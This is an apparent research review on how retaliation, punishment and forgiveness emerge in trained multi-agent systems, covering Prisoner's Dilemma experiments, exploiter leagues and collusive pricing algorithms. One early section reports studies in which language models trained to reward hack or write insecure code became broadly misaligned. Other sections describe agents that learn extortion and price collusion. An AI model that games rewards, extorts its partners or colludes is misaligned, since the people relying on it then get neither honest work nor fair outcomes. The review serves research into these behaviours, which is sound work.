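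The last route is **faulty generalisation**, which includes the untested punishment. If a brief punishment and a permanent one score equally in training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent will use when a partner finally defects. The choice might instead depend on the order in which the agent learned things, or on a built-in bias of the network towards simple solutions. Macé and colleagues conjecture that "harm those who defect" could be simpler to learn than a calculation of when punishment is worthwhile. The comparison of simple machines points to another possibility, that the agent learns no punishment at all.

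### How widely trained behaviour spreads

Narrow training sometimes has broad effects on language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe how training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. They say that many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating, in which an answer games the scoring rule. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and some also became misaligned more generally.

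Both results came from training on examples of bad behaviour, whereas population training mostly works through rewards. Two large open-weight models that learned through reward alone to cheat on coding tasks also cheated on some new tasks, but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. Good behaviour may also spread. OpenAI found encouraging evidence that reinforcement learning towards beneficial behaviour carries over to new situations. These experiments make it plausible that a retaliatory habit could spread, but none of them trained a model to retaliate, so we can't estimate from them how likely that is.

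### Whether the policy contains a preference at all

One objection to all four routes is that a policy can punish forever without any preference for harm. Grim, for example, has two internal states, and neither represents what the opponent wants or how many points the opponent loses. A neural network could learn much the same rule.

Macé and colleagues say they would have reason to abandon this line of work if networks trained extensively in mixed-motive games did not learn motivations that depend on whether other agents get what they want. The question is also open for language models. Slama, Souly and colleagues note in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) that researchers have yet to test rigorously whether models have consistent preferences that influence what they do.

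An experimenter could test whether an agent wants offenders to suffer by changing what its punishment does. If the agent has learned to defect against offenders, the experimenter could alter the payoffs so that its defection gives the offender extra points. An agent that wants the offender to suffer should stop defecting once it understands the change, and look for another way to do harm. If it understands the change and keeps defecting without gaining by it, it is probably following a learned rule.

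## Reciprocity learned from varied and past partners

Training can adjust how harshly an agent retaliates only once the agent has begun to retaliate. Neural networks that learn independently in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually don't learn to retaliate, because they end up defecting in every round. Several experiments got a different result by changing the partners that agents meet.

### Why independent learners usually defect

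In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained pairs of agents on a game in which mutual cooperation pays 2 points each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner loses 2. Matches lasted ten rounds on average, long enough for either Grim or Tit for Tat to deter defection. Agents that trained only on their own reward still learned to defect throughout.

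New agents act almost at random, so neither responds to the other's moves. Against a partner that cooperates half the time whatever happens, cooperating earns an average of 0 points a round and defecting earns 2. Both agents therefore learn to defect, which leaves no cooperation for retaliation to protect.

Agents learn to cooperate much more easily with a partner that already reciprocates. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes a method for training a reciprocating agent. The researchers froze the trained agent and paired it with ordinary learners, which cooperated with it although they would otherwise have ended up not cooperating.

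Simpler learners sometimes escape mutual defection on their own. Basic Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two Q-learners can reach high cooperation if they give enough weight to past experience and future rewards, and they sustain it with the Win-Stay Lose-Shift strategy.

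*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses two identical Q-learners that remember one round and rarely explore. Only three of their pure strategies can be stable: always-defect, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and the memory-one version of Grim, which holds a grudge. Tit for Tat is never stable, because against a partner that copies your last move, cooperating now has the same effect on your future rewards whatever happened in the last round. You should therefore either always cooperate or always defect, and copying has no advantage.

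### Partners with uncertain motives

Baker wanted agents to meet both cooperative and uncooperative partners during training. At the start of each episode, the program sorted the agents into random groups and gave the members of each group random shares in one another's reward. Each agent received only a noisy reading of these shares, along with the reading's noise level. Some readings were much noisier than others. In the tests, agents played the original game with no shared rewards.

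To see what sharing does, suppose an agent gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth:

4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w

In a single round, cooperating is therefore better when w is above 1/3, whether the partner cooperates or defects. In the two-player version, the program put both agents in the same group half the time, and w exceeded 1/3 in three-quarters of those cases. So an agent had a direct reason to cooperate in about three-eighths of all cases and to defect in the rest.

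An agent with a poor reading of its partner had to infer from the partner's behaviour whether they belonged to the same group. A partner that cooperated probably did, so it made sense to cooperate back, while one that defected probably didn't. The first retaliation may therefore have been a guess about the relationship, not an attempt to deter. It would still deter defection, because even a selfish agent earns more by cooperating with a partner that responds in kind.

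Agents trained this way cooperated with each other in the original game. To check that they weren't simply cooperating with everyone, Baker had them play ten rounds against a program that always defected and ten against one that always cooperated. They defected more often against the defector. Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered:

| Training | Behaviour in the original game |
|---|---|
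| Full method | Agents cooperate with each other and retaliate against a defector |
| No shared rewards | Agents always defect |
| Shared rewards, but no uncertainty about them | Agents cooperate, but retaliation is less stable |
| Both agents get the same noisy reading | Agents always defect |
| Readings differ but are equally noisy | Agents cooperate, often even with a constant defector |
| Full method without past versions as partners | Retaliation is much less stable |

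The last row is the most relevant to leagues. In the full method, each agent had a 10% chance of being an earlier version, drawn uniformly from all saved versions. Baker found this crucial. This is probably because, once the current agents cooperate, only older versions still defect often enough to keep retaliation in use. But past versions were not enough by themselves. The selfish agents apparently also met them in 10% of cases and still learned to defect, presumably because most of their predecessors were defectors too.

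### Learning reputations

In another experiment, Baker trained three agents together. Two of them, chosen at random, played each round while the third watched. To test an agent, Baker replaced one of the others with a program that always cooperated or always defected, and kept the tested agent out of the game until the last round. That agent usually defected against the defector and cooperated with the cooperator, although it had never played against either. It had learned to punish on behalf of others, or at least to protect itself based on what it had seen.

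A harder test measured whether an agent could recognise justified defection. The agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent to establish cooperation. It then watched that partner play a constant defector, and finally played both of them. Ideally, it would still cooperate with its old partner, even if that partner had just defected against the defector. The agents did cooperate more with the old partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some training runs, but they were far from perfect. They improved greatly when they met past versions more often during training.

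Baker later also tried negative shares, which reward an agent when another loses points, and reported that reputations then emerged much more reliably. This is slightly worrying because training some agents to be spiteful may be a good way to teach others whom to punish, but Baker didn't report whether any of the spite remained when the negative shares were removed.

Shared rewards also produced hostility unrelated to punishment. In a survival game called Oasis, three agents competed for food that could support only two, and they could attack one another. After training with uncertain reward shares, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance against it, not necessarily in response to anything it had done.

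None of these tests measured forgiveness, because no scripted opponent defected and then went back to cooperating. Baker's agents would have scored the same whether they kept retaliating or resumed cooperating as soon as their opponent did.

### Random strategies as partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) changed only the pool of partners, not the rewards. Their agents played half their matches against other learners and half against memory-one players whose probabilities of cooperating, including on the opening move, were all random. Matches lasted 100 rounds, and agents had no information about which kind of partner they were facing.

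In this version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. If a partner responds only to the learner's last move, the learner gains by cooperating when this raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 1/2. That is true of only one in eight such random players. A learner therefore has to exploit most of the random players while recognising the few that reward cooperation.

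The researchers trained agents with either A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, or Predictive Policy Improvement. The second method trains a network to predict the rest of the match, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours the moves with the best predicted results. With either method, agents trained in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues explain this result as a chain of steps, which they tested separately:

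1. They trained an agent only against random players. It learned to identify its opponent during a match and switch to the best reply, without any change to its weights.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the frozen agent's willingness to adapt to obtain more cooperation than it gave.
3. They took two extortionate agents and trained them against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during a match, and weight updates then reinforced the change.

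In the mixed pool, these effects occur together. The random players force an agent to keep adapting, which leaves it open to extortion by other learners. When two learners try to extort each other, they end up cooperating. This reciprocity is rather surprising because it arises from attempts to exploit the partner.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extortionate agents became more cooperative at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The A2C extortioner had also obtained about 1.25 points a round from its frozen victim, compared with 1 point for mutual cooperation and an average of about 0.9 for the extortioner trained with the predictive method. It apparently did this with a complicated trick suited to that particular victim.

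Defection returned when the researchers removed the random players from the pool. For the predictive method, they also changed the data used to pretrain the network, so that comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of removing the random players. Defection also returned when they kept the random players but told each agent when it was facing another learner and, when it wasn't, what strategy the random player was using. An agent with this information no longer has to infer it from the match. It can treat games against other learners as a separate problem, in which it learns to defect as usual.

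### What the mixed pool leaves unmeasured

The agents trained by Weis and colleagues must be able to withhold cooperation, since they defected heavily against random players that did not respond like Tit for Tat. But the researchers didn't report what two fully trained agents do after one of them defects by mistake. The agents also had no way to punish another player at a cost to themselves, so the results can't show whether they would.

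In this pool, as in one with frozen defectors, an agent has better reason to forgive a late defection than an early one. If trained learners defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, a partner that first defects in round 2 has about a 4% chance of being a learner, compared with about 87% for one that first defects after 20 rounds of mutual cooperation.

An early slip could therefore lead the agent to misidentify its partner and act as if it held a grudge. If the partner kept cooperating, the agent might eventually correct the mistake, unless it found that it could exploit the partner without losing that cooperation.

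### Choosing partners

Agents can also learn to retaliate if they can choose whom they play. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a population of Q-learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, every agent saw everyone's last move and picked a partner, who couldn't refuse. When the program paired agents at random instead, they all learned to defect.

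With partner choice, the population went through four phases:

1. At first the agents chose badly and learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had begun to pick partners that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them. This gave cooperators more games, and some agents started to cooperate with one another.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against partners whose last move was a defection. Exploitation fell sharply, and Tit for Tat spread.
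4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played Tit for Tat.

Tit for Tat can't be stable for the isolated pair of learners described earlier. But when partners vary, a partner's last move helps show what kind of agent it is, so copying that move is a reasonable way to treat cooperators and defectors differently.

When an agent defected against a defector, others could see that defection in the next round and were less likely to choose that agent as a partner. During the third phase, the agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they had no defections on their record and left the punishing to others. Tit for Tat still spread because each agent learned from its own rewards. If the program had copied the weights of the highest scorers, as population-based training does, it would have favoured the always-cooperators at that point and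 might have left the population open to defectors again.

The forgiveness in this result came from the design. Agents saw only their partner's last move, so apart from occasional random actions they could learn just four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, Tit for Tat and its opposite. They couldn't hold a grudge or be deliberately generous. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes earlier imitation-based simulations in which Tit for Tat sometimes prepared the way for Generous Tit for Tat, a strategy that Anastassacos and colleagues' agents couldn't have learned.

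### Punishment as a separate action

In all these games, agents retaliate by defecting, which also protects them from further losses. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, gave agents a separate punishment with no such benefit. After each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could pay 10 points to take 3 from another. It received a bonus if the target had defected, and the size of the bonus decided the outcome:

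| Bonus for punishing a defector | Punisher's net result | What the populations learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | No effective punishment, and no cooperation |
| 12 | +2 | To punish defectors, and then to cooperate |

With the smaller bonus, agents didn't learn to punish defectors, even when they had public reputations and could choose their partners. Punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation, which could in principle have brought it better partners later, but the agents didn't learn this. With the larger bonus, they learned to punish for the bonus itself. Their punishment did promote cooperation, but it is poor evidence that training selects for punishment because of its deterrent effect.

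The agents also punished cooperators. When they could punish only their own partners, this was common for about the first 140 episodes. It discouraged cooperation, which didn't take off until around episode 350. By then they punished only defectors. When agents punished players in games they hadn't joined, cooperation came sooner, but some punishment of cooperators persisted to the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became scarce before every agent had learned to tell them from cooperators.

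Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, consider it unrealistic to assume that punishing directly benefits the punisher. In the Coin Game, one of their experiments, an agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents trained with extra reward for punishing ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Standard learners that could punish but got no such bonus generally failed to use punishment well.

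Tang and colleagues instead wrote the punishment rule themselves. A separate network learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punisher's reward, and the program treats those actions as defection. The fine and the punisher's own loss both grow with the severity of the offence. In a group game that allowed full, partial or no contributions, the weight on the fine was 1 for no contribution, 0.79 and 0.70 for two levels of small contribution, and 0 for a full contribution.

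The program also keeps track of whether punishment works:

probability of punishing = 1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection)

Against an opponent that never stops defecting, the agent therefore punishes less and less often, while Grim would keep punishing until the end of the match. Agents with this rule reached high collective rewards in four games, including one with 12 players.

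Removing the declining probability barely changed the agents' collective reward when they played each other in the Coin Game (24.617 without it, 24.628 with it), because they soon learned to avoid punishment and seldom triggered the rule. The difference showed only against opponents that ignored punishment. Selection on the reward from these cooperative games would therefore have favored the more restrained version very little.

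### Pricing algorithms that train with one rival

The best-known evidence of forgiving retaliation comes from agents trained in pairs rather than in a population. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of Q-learning programs to set prices in a simulated market, where keeping prices high corresponds to cooperation and undercutting the rival to defection. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last period. The pairs learned to charge well above the competitive price, and in the main experiment they gained about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

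The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its own price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. The size of the forced cut hardly affected the rival's response. From a shared price of 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 after both large and small cuts, still above the competitive price of about 1.47.

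Calvano and colleagues never saw a permanent price war. They attribute this to the random price changes the programs made to explore during training. Any pair that responded to one with a permanent price war would have been stuck in it until both happened to try high prices again. This agrees with the evidence from evolved Prisoner's Dilemma strategies that noise in training makes punishment milder.

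Other researchers dispute that the programs learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and reproduced the original pattern. They then froze the programs and tried other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One program raises its price instead of cutting it | The rival still cuts its price, in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
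| Both programs start from any of the 225 possible price pairs | They return to the same prices or price cycle, in 914 of 1,024 pairs |
| Each program meets one that cooperates until undercut, then charges the competitive price for good | 77% undercut it within four periods |
| Each program meets a partner from a different training run | The average price moves most of the way back to the competitive level |
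| A planner works out the most profitable way to deviate | It increases profit by an average of 17.5% |

The first result, which Epivent and Lambin had found earlier, is the strongest evidence against punishment. A program responds in much the same way when its rival raises its price, which benefits the program, as when the rival cuts it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that after any disturbance, the two programs pass through low prices and then return to where they started. In their view, the high prices last because the programs stop exploring and never discover a better way to deviate.

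High prices also don't require punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler programs, which estimate demand and then choose the most profitable price, can reach high prices without learning to make threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute Q-learners' high prices to imperfect exploration.

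Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small price cut, both programs cut their prices further before recovering, which the researchers thought unlikely in a system merely returning to a stable state. But the price drop after a favourable change weakens that argument. Their claim that a simple price cut is unprofitable has held up better, since it was true in 92% of the new pairs. The response therefore deters simple price cuts, but the programs don't seem to have learned a general rule for punishing deviations.

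One would expect this failure with new partners from programs trained with a single rival. Each program had learned to respond to that rival's price changes, and its training did not reward learning what a price cut by an unfamiliar partner might mean.

### Which pools produced retaliation, and whether it was forgiving

Retaliation emerged most clearly when agents met both cooperators and defectors and had to tell them apart by their behaviour. Random reward shares, past versions of the agents, random strategies and partner choice all helped create these conditions. An explicit reward for punishing also produced retaliation, but it taught agents to seek the reward.

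| Experiment | Source of retaliation | Could agents have held a grudge? | What happened when the offender cooperated again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Uncertain reward shares and past versions | Yes | Not tested |
| Weis and colleagues | Random memory-one players | Yes | Not reported |
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Partner choice | No, they saw only the last move | Tit for Tat forgave at once |
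| Dasgupta and Musolesi | A bonus for punishing defectors | No, the punishing network saw only the last moves | Punishment depended only on the latest offence |
| Tang and colleagues | A rule written by the researchers | No, the rule punished only current defection | Punishment stopped |
| Calvano and colleagues | Training with one rival | Yes, in a simple form | Prices recovered, though it is disputed whether the drop was punishment |

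Of the agents covered here, only the pricing programs both could have learned a permanent punishment and were observed after the offence had ended. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the same table of prices can hold such a rule by writing one in which a program uses its own low price as a signal to keep punishing. Calvano and colleagues found no such rule among the trained programs, which is modest evidence against permanent punishment emerging from training with plenty of exploration.

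The question is still open for the neural agents that remember a whole match. An easy test would be to force one of two trained agents to defect once. Repeating the test with agents that had met different numbers of past versions would show whether meeting more of them makes retaliation more or less forgiving.

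## What exploiter agents teach in mixed-motive games

An exploiter in AlphaStar's league could gain only what its target lost, because the game was zero-sum. In a mixed-motive game, an exploiter could pursue any of three goals:

- maximise its own payoff, u_E
- minimise the target's payoff, u_T
- maximise the gap between them, u_E − u_T

In a two-player zero-sum game, u_T = −u_E, so all three goals lead to the same behaviour. The goals lead to different behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a target learns different things from each kind of exploiter.

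### Three exploiters in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose an exploiter learns the best way to pursue its goal against a frozen target, in matches that last ten rounds on average. The target's expected totals are:

| Target | Against a payoff maximiser | Against a payoff minimiser or gap maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0 (exploiter defects) | 0 (exploiter defects) |
| Always-defect | 10 (exploiter defects) | 10 (exploiter defects) |
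| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 4.7 (exploiter defects) | 4.7 (exploiter defects) |
| Tit for Tat | 30 (exploiter cooperates) | 9 (exploiter defects) |
| Grim | 30 (exploiter cooperates) | 9 (exploiter defects) |

Tit for Tat and Grim deter the payoff maximiser in matches of this length. Win-Stay Lose-Shift narrowly fails to deter it, because constant defection against it earns about 31 points, while cooperating earns 30. A target that meets payoff maximisers therefore does best by retaliating in a way that makes defection unprofitable.

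Retaliation can't deter the payoff minimiser, because its own losses don't count in its objective. It always defects, which cuts the target's payoff for that round from 3 to 0 or from 5 to 1. The gap maximiser also always defects, since this improves the gap by 5 points whatever the target does. All the target can do is protect itself by no longer cooperating, and always-defect then scores slightly better than the retaliators.

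Grim and Tit for Tat score the same in both columns. The hostile exploiters can't take advantage of Tit for Tat's forgiveness, because to regain its cooperation they must first cooperate while it defects, which gives it 5 points. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove more generally that in any symmetric game with two players and two actions, no opponent can outscore Tit for Tat over a whole match by more than the largest gap possible in one round, here 5 points. Grim has the same guarantee.

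Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, does not deter an exploiter that alternates between defecting and cooperating. The exploiter outscores it by 5 points every two rounds and averages 4 points a round, so an agent maximising its own payoff would also alternate. Training against exploiters therefore favours prompt retaliation, but it favours retaliation that never stops only in the very short matches where Grim deters defection and Tit for Tat doesn't.

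*Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) shows that Tit for Tat equalises the two players' expected payoffs in a broader class of games, known as potential games. In rock-paper-scissors, which is not a potential game, an exploiter can beat Tit for Tat in every round after the first by playing whatever beats the exploiter's own previous move.

### Exploiters that sabotage their own side

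In a shared-reward game, an exploiter that minimises its target's reward also lowers its own. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two players do well if their choices match, but the exploiter also has an action that loses both of them a point. The exploiter always picks that action, and the target learns nothing useful because no reply improves its score.

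The same thing happened in a larger game, in which two agents score when they meet carrying coins of the same colour. The payoff minimiser collected no coins, and all seven targets tested scored 0 against it. A target that trained against such an exploiter also ended training with a score of 0, while ordinary self-play reached 0.98.

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, rational policy gradient, is meant to restrict the exploiter to policies that would be a best reply to some possible partner:

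1. The exploiter trains mainly to maximise its own reward alongside an extra agent, called a manipulator.
2. The program looks ahead to how this training will change the exploiter's play against the real target.
3. It adjusts the manipulator so that these changes lower the target's reward.
4. After training, the program discards the manipulator.

With this restriction, a target trained against an exploiter reached 0.65 in the coin game and scored 0.88 and 0.72 against two restricted kinds of attack. The self-play target scored 0.96 against one attack but only 0.16 against the other. In Overcooked, a restricted exploiter reduced a target's reward from 240 to 4.6 by moving counterclockwise around the kitchen when the target expected its partner to move clockwise. This is a real weakness, since a well-meaning partner might also move counterclockwise. The researchers have not proved that training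 always produces exploiters that obey the restriction.

The remedy rules out pointless sabotage but still permits hostility that could benefit the exploiter. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. In one common version, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Going straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves, so the remedy allows it.

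In their version of Chicken, with a 10-point penalty for crashing, Lauffer and colleagues found that the payoff minimiser always went straight, with or without the remedy, and the target learned to swerve. A payoff minimiser teaches a target to give in when resisting would leave it worse off than yielding, as in Chicken, and to stop cooperating when cooperating leaves it exposed, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The remedy should make no difference in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma either, since always defecting is the best reply to an unconditional cooperator.

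### Exploiters that retaliation deters

In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) trained cooperators against a growing league of exploiters that maximised their own payoffs. Six agents share a resource for 100 steps, and on each step every agent either claims the next unit or yields. If one agent claims, it gets the whole unit. If several claim, they waste a fraction c of it and split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received least.

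A cooperator can retaliate against a free-rider by contesting its claim. If one cooperator does so, it and the free-rider each get (1 − c)/2. When c is 0.9, the cooperator gets 0.05 instead of 0, and the free-rider gets 0.05 instead of 1. Retaliation therefore slightly increases the cooperator's immediate reward, even if it deters nobody.

Savcı then trained a new exploiter against the finished cooperators. It almost never claimed in the first three quarters of an episode, then claimed on about 65% of steps in the last quarter, when there was little time left to punish it. With c at 0.9, the exploiter took about 1.2 times its fair share. A scripted agent that always claimed, regardless of punishment, took 3.93 times its fair share, so the cooperators' defence depended on the opponent responding to incentives.

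The Learned Deviator that Kramár and colleagues tuned in Diplomacy also waited until late to break an agreement. Under the non-aggression protocol, it won 53.1% of the games in which it did so.

Training against exploiters that learn worked better than training against a fixed defector. When cooperators had trained only against the always-claiming script, a new exploiter took between 1.90 and 2.24 times its fair share, depending on c. After league training, the range was 1.20 to 1.51. Two simpler schemes, with one or four exploiters that kept learning alongside the cooperators, did about as well as the league at the two values of c that Savcı tested. So most of the benefit seems to come from training against exploiters that adapt, and less from keeping frozen copies of earlier ones.

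Savcı also tested the extreme case in which contesting a unit destroys it (c = 1). Exploiters got exactly their fair share against hand-written Grim and Tit for Tat rules, but about 1.8 times their fair share against league-trained cooperators. Savcı attributes the difference to the learned punishment being probabilistic, whereas Grim's is permanent. League training did not produce lasting punishment here, even though it would have deterred exploiters better and the cooperators could see how often each agent had claimed. This is only one game, and the cooperators were trained on their group's average payoff minus a measure of inequality, so agents trained on their own rewards might behave differently.

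### Training against the best reply

A league that contains payoff maximisers doesn't necessarily teach deterrence. A frozen exploiter that learned to defect against a trusting target may keep defecting whatever its partner does, in which case later learners can protect themselves but can't deter it. Ordinary weight updates also don't reward retaliation for its effect on what the next exploiter learns.

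*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against a "detective", an opponent that approximates the best reply to the agent's current policy. The agent's updates account for how changing its policy would change the detective's behaviour.

In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the detective searches its possible sequences of moves, samples the agent's replies, and chooses the sequence that earns it the most. The agent receives its own payoff from that sequence, and its update also covers its replies in the sequences the detective rejected, because those replies influenced the choice. Training can therefore reinforce a threat of retaliation that deters the detective from defecting, even though the agent never carries it out. But once a threat is harsh enough to deter, making it harsher no longer changes the detective's choice.

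The agents learned Tit for Tat, although seeing only the last round would equally have let them learn the memory-one version of Grim. They also remained forgiving when trained without an additional self-play term that encouraged them to cooperate with copies of themselves. These agents defected in the first round but still responded to later moves as Tit for Tat does. This makes sense because a detective has a reason to cooperate with a defecting agent only if the agent will cooperate in return. However, they no longer cooperated with their own copies, and when trained with exact expected payoffs instead of sampled games, they learned extortion.

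The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which taking a partner's coin corresponds to defecting. They compared their agents with POLA, an earlier method that looks only a few steps ahead in the opponent's learning:

| Coin Game measure | Best Response Shaping | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| Defected after cooperating and meeting a defection | 798 of 950 times (84%) | 22 of 72 times (31%) |
| Cooperated after the other side cooperated | 99% | 87% |
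| Payoff against a constant defector | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Did a search for the best reply fully cooperate? | Yes | No |

The POLA agents lost less to a constant defector, but opponents still earned more by defecting against them than by cooperating. Lower losses to a defector are therefore poor evidence that an agent deters defection. To deter it, an agent must respond to cooperation and defection differently enough that the opponent earns more by cooperating.

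Aghajohari and colleagues' figures imply that their Coin Game agents cooperated on more than a quarter of the turns right after both sides had defected, which Grim would never do. The researchers didn't test forgiveness directly, and some of those turns may not have been deliberate cooperation, because the count includes any turn on which the agent didn't take its partner's coin.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* similarly seeks language-model strategies that give self-interested partners a reason to cooperate, and that stop cooperating when there is evidence that a partner is uncooperative.

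### A learned update rule

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the learning rule itself. After each match, a network uses the agent's own record of play to adjust the agent's probability of cooperating on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD). The rule's score is a weighted average of the agent's payoffs over 100 matches. The opponent may also be learning during those matches, so the rule can score higher by changing the opponent's policy in ways that raise the agent's later payoffs.

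The rule first trained with copies of itself (40%), naive learners (40%), near-constant cooperators (10%) and near-constant defectors (10%). A naive learner changes its policy after each match in the direction that would have raised its own payoff. Six further rounds then added exploiters:

1. The researchers froze the rule and trained a new exploiter to maximise its own payoff against it. Before each match, the exploiter could see the agent's current policy.
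2. They chose a mix of all the exploiters so far that kept the payoffs of earlier versions of the rule as low as possible.
3. They resumed training the rule, with 30% of the weight on this mix and the rest on copies, naive learners and fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat.

The exploiters learned to maximise their own payoffs, but the program weighted them by how much they hurt the rule. In a version for the Coin Game, it weighted them by the gap between the two payoffs. A training method can thus use one goal to train exploiters and another to choose which ones the learner meets.

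#### Exploiting learners and cooperating with copies

When the trained agent played a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both at first cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%, and the agent was getting 4.39 points a round. Over all the matches, the learner averaged 0.90 points a round, less than it would have got from mutual defection.

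The agent's final policy would not have achieved this by itself. When Lee and colleagues used that policy unchanged from the first match, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and the agent's payoff in the last match was 1.37. The agent had to change its behaviour as the learner changed. It may have done this partly by punishing defection, but they didn't identify which changes made the learner cooperate. The result resembles the extortion of adaptive partners that Weis and colleagues found, although here the adaptation happens between matches.

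But when the agent played a copy of itself, both sides cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and in 99.8% by the end, including when the two rules came from separate training runs. In self-play, the researchers credited each copy with the pair's average payoff, which directly rewards cooperation. A variant trained only in self-play also learned to cooperate fully, so exploiters weren't necessary for this cooperation.

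In a tournament of nine methods, the rule had the best Prisoner's Dilemma score, 2.18 points a round, although it finished behind its opponent in six of eight pairings. Much of its score came from the naive learner, against which it averaged 3.96. Without that pairing, its average would have been 1.93, still the highest. Like the strategies that Harper and colleagues evolved to score points, it did well without outscoring most opponents.

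#### A stand-off in Chicken

Lee and colleagues also entered the rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma in a Chicken tournament, without further training. Two earlier methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, usually went straight. The rule did not yield, so the two sides mostly crashed. Against M-FOS, the rule averaged 0.11 points a round and M-FOS averaged 0.30. The rule would have averaged at least 1 by swerving every time.

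This behavior was probably carried over from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where refusing to cooperate with a constant defector is the right response, although it looks like costly retaliation. A rule trained on Chicken itself did yield, and averaged 0.98 against M-FOS, which got 3.87. Yielding raised the rule's tournament score from 1.81 to 2.11 in a field without SHAPER, but also made the rule much easier to exploit.

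An agent that refuses to yield can therefore deter exploiters that have time to learn how it behaves, but it does badly against opponents that won't back down. The rule trained on Chicken also faced exploiters in training, so exploiter training doesn't always produce agents that refuse to yield. Some of its training opponents almost always went straight, which may be how it learned to yield.

#### What the exploiter rounds changed

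Lee and colleagues compared each rule before and after the six exploiter rounds. To measure exploitability, they trained a new exploiter against the rule and subtracted what a reference strategy earned against that rule from what the exploiter earned. The reference strategy was an even mix of heads and tails in matching pennies and Tit for Tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Measure | Before | After | Clear difference? |
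|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability in matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | Yes, lower in all 10 runs |
| Exploitability in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | No, lower in 3 of 5 runs |
| Prisoner's Dilemma tournament score | 2.162 | 2.182 | No |
| Chicken score, using the Prisoner's Dilemma rule | 1.531 | 1.520 | No |

Exploiters clearly helped only in the zero-sum game, where the exploiter's gain is the rule's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a new exploiter could do only slightly better than Tit for Tat even before the exploiter rounds, so there may have been little left to learn. In Chicken, exploiters don't seem to have caused the stand-off, since the rule scored about as badly without them.

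The comparison doesn't isolate the exploiters' effect, even in matching pennies. The six rounds added 1,200 training steps to the original 800, along with new fixed strategies and a wider range of naive learners. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues would have needed a version with the same extra training but no exploiters.

### Experiment and reasoning about grudges

None of these experiments compared all three kinds of exploiter, and none directly measured whether exploiter training makes agents hold grudges. The claims have different support:

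| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Retaliation can deter payoff-maximising exploiters | Experiments by Savcı, Kramár and colleagues, and Aghajohari and colleagues |
| Payoff minimisers sabotage shared-reward games | Experiments by Lauffer and colleagues |
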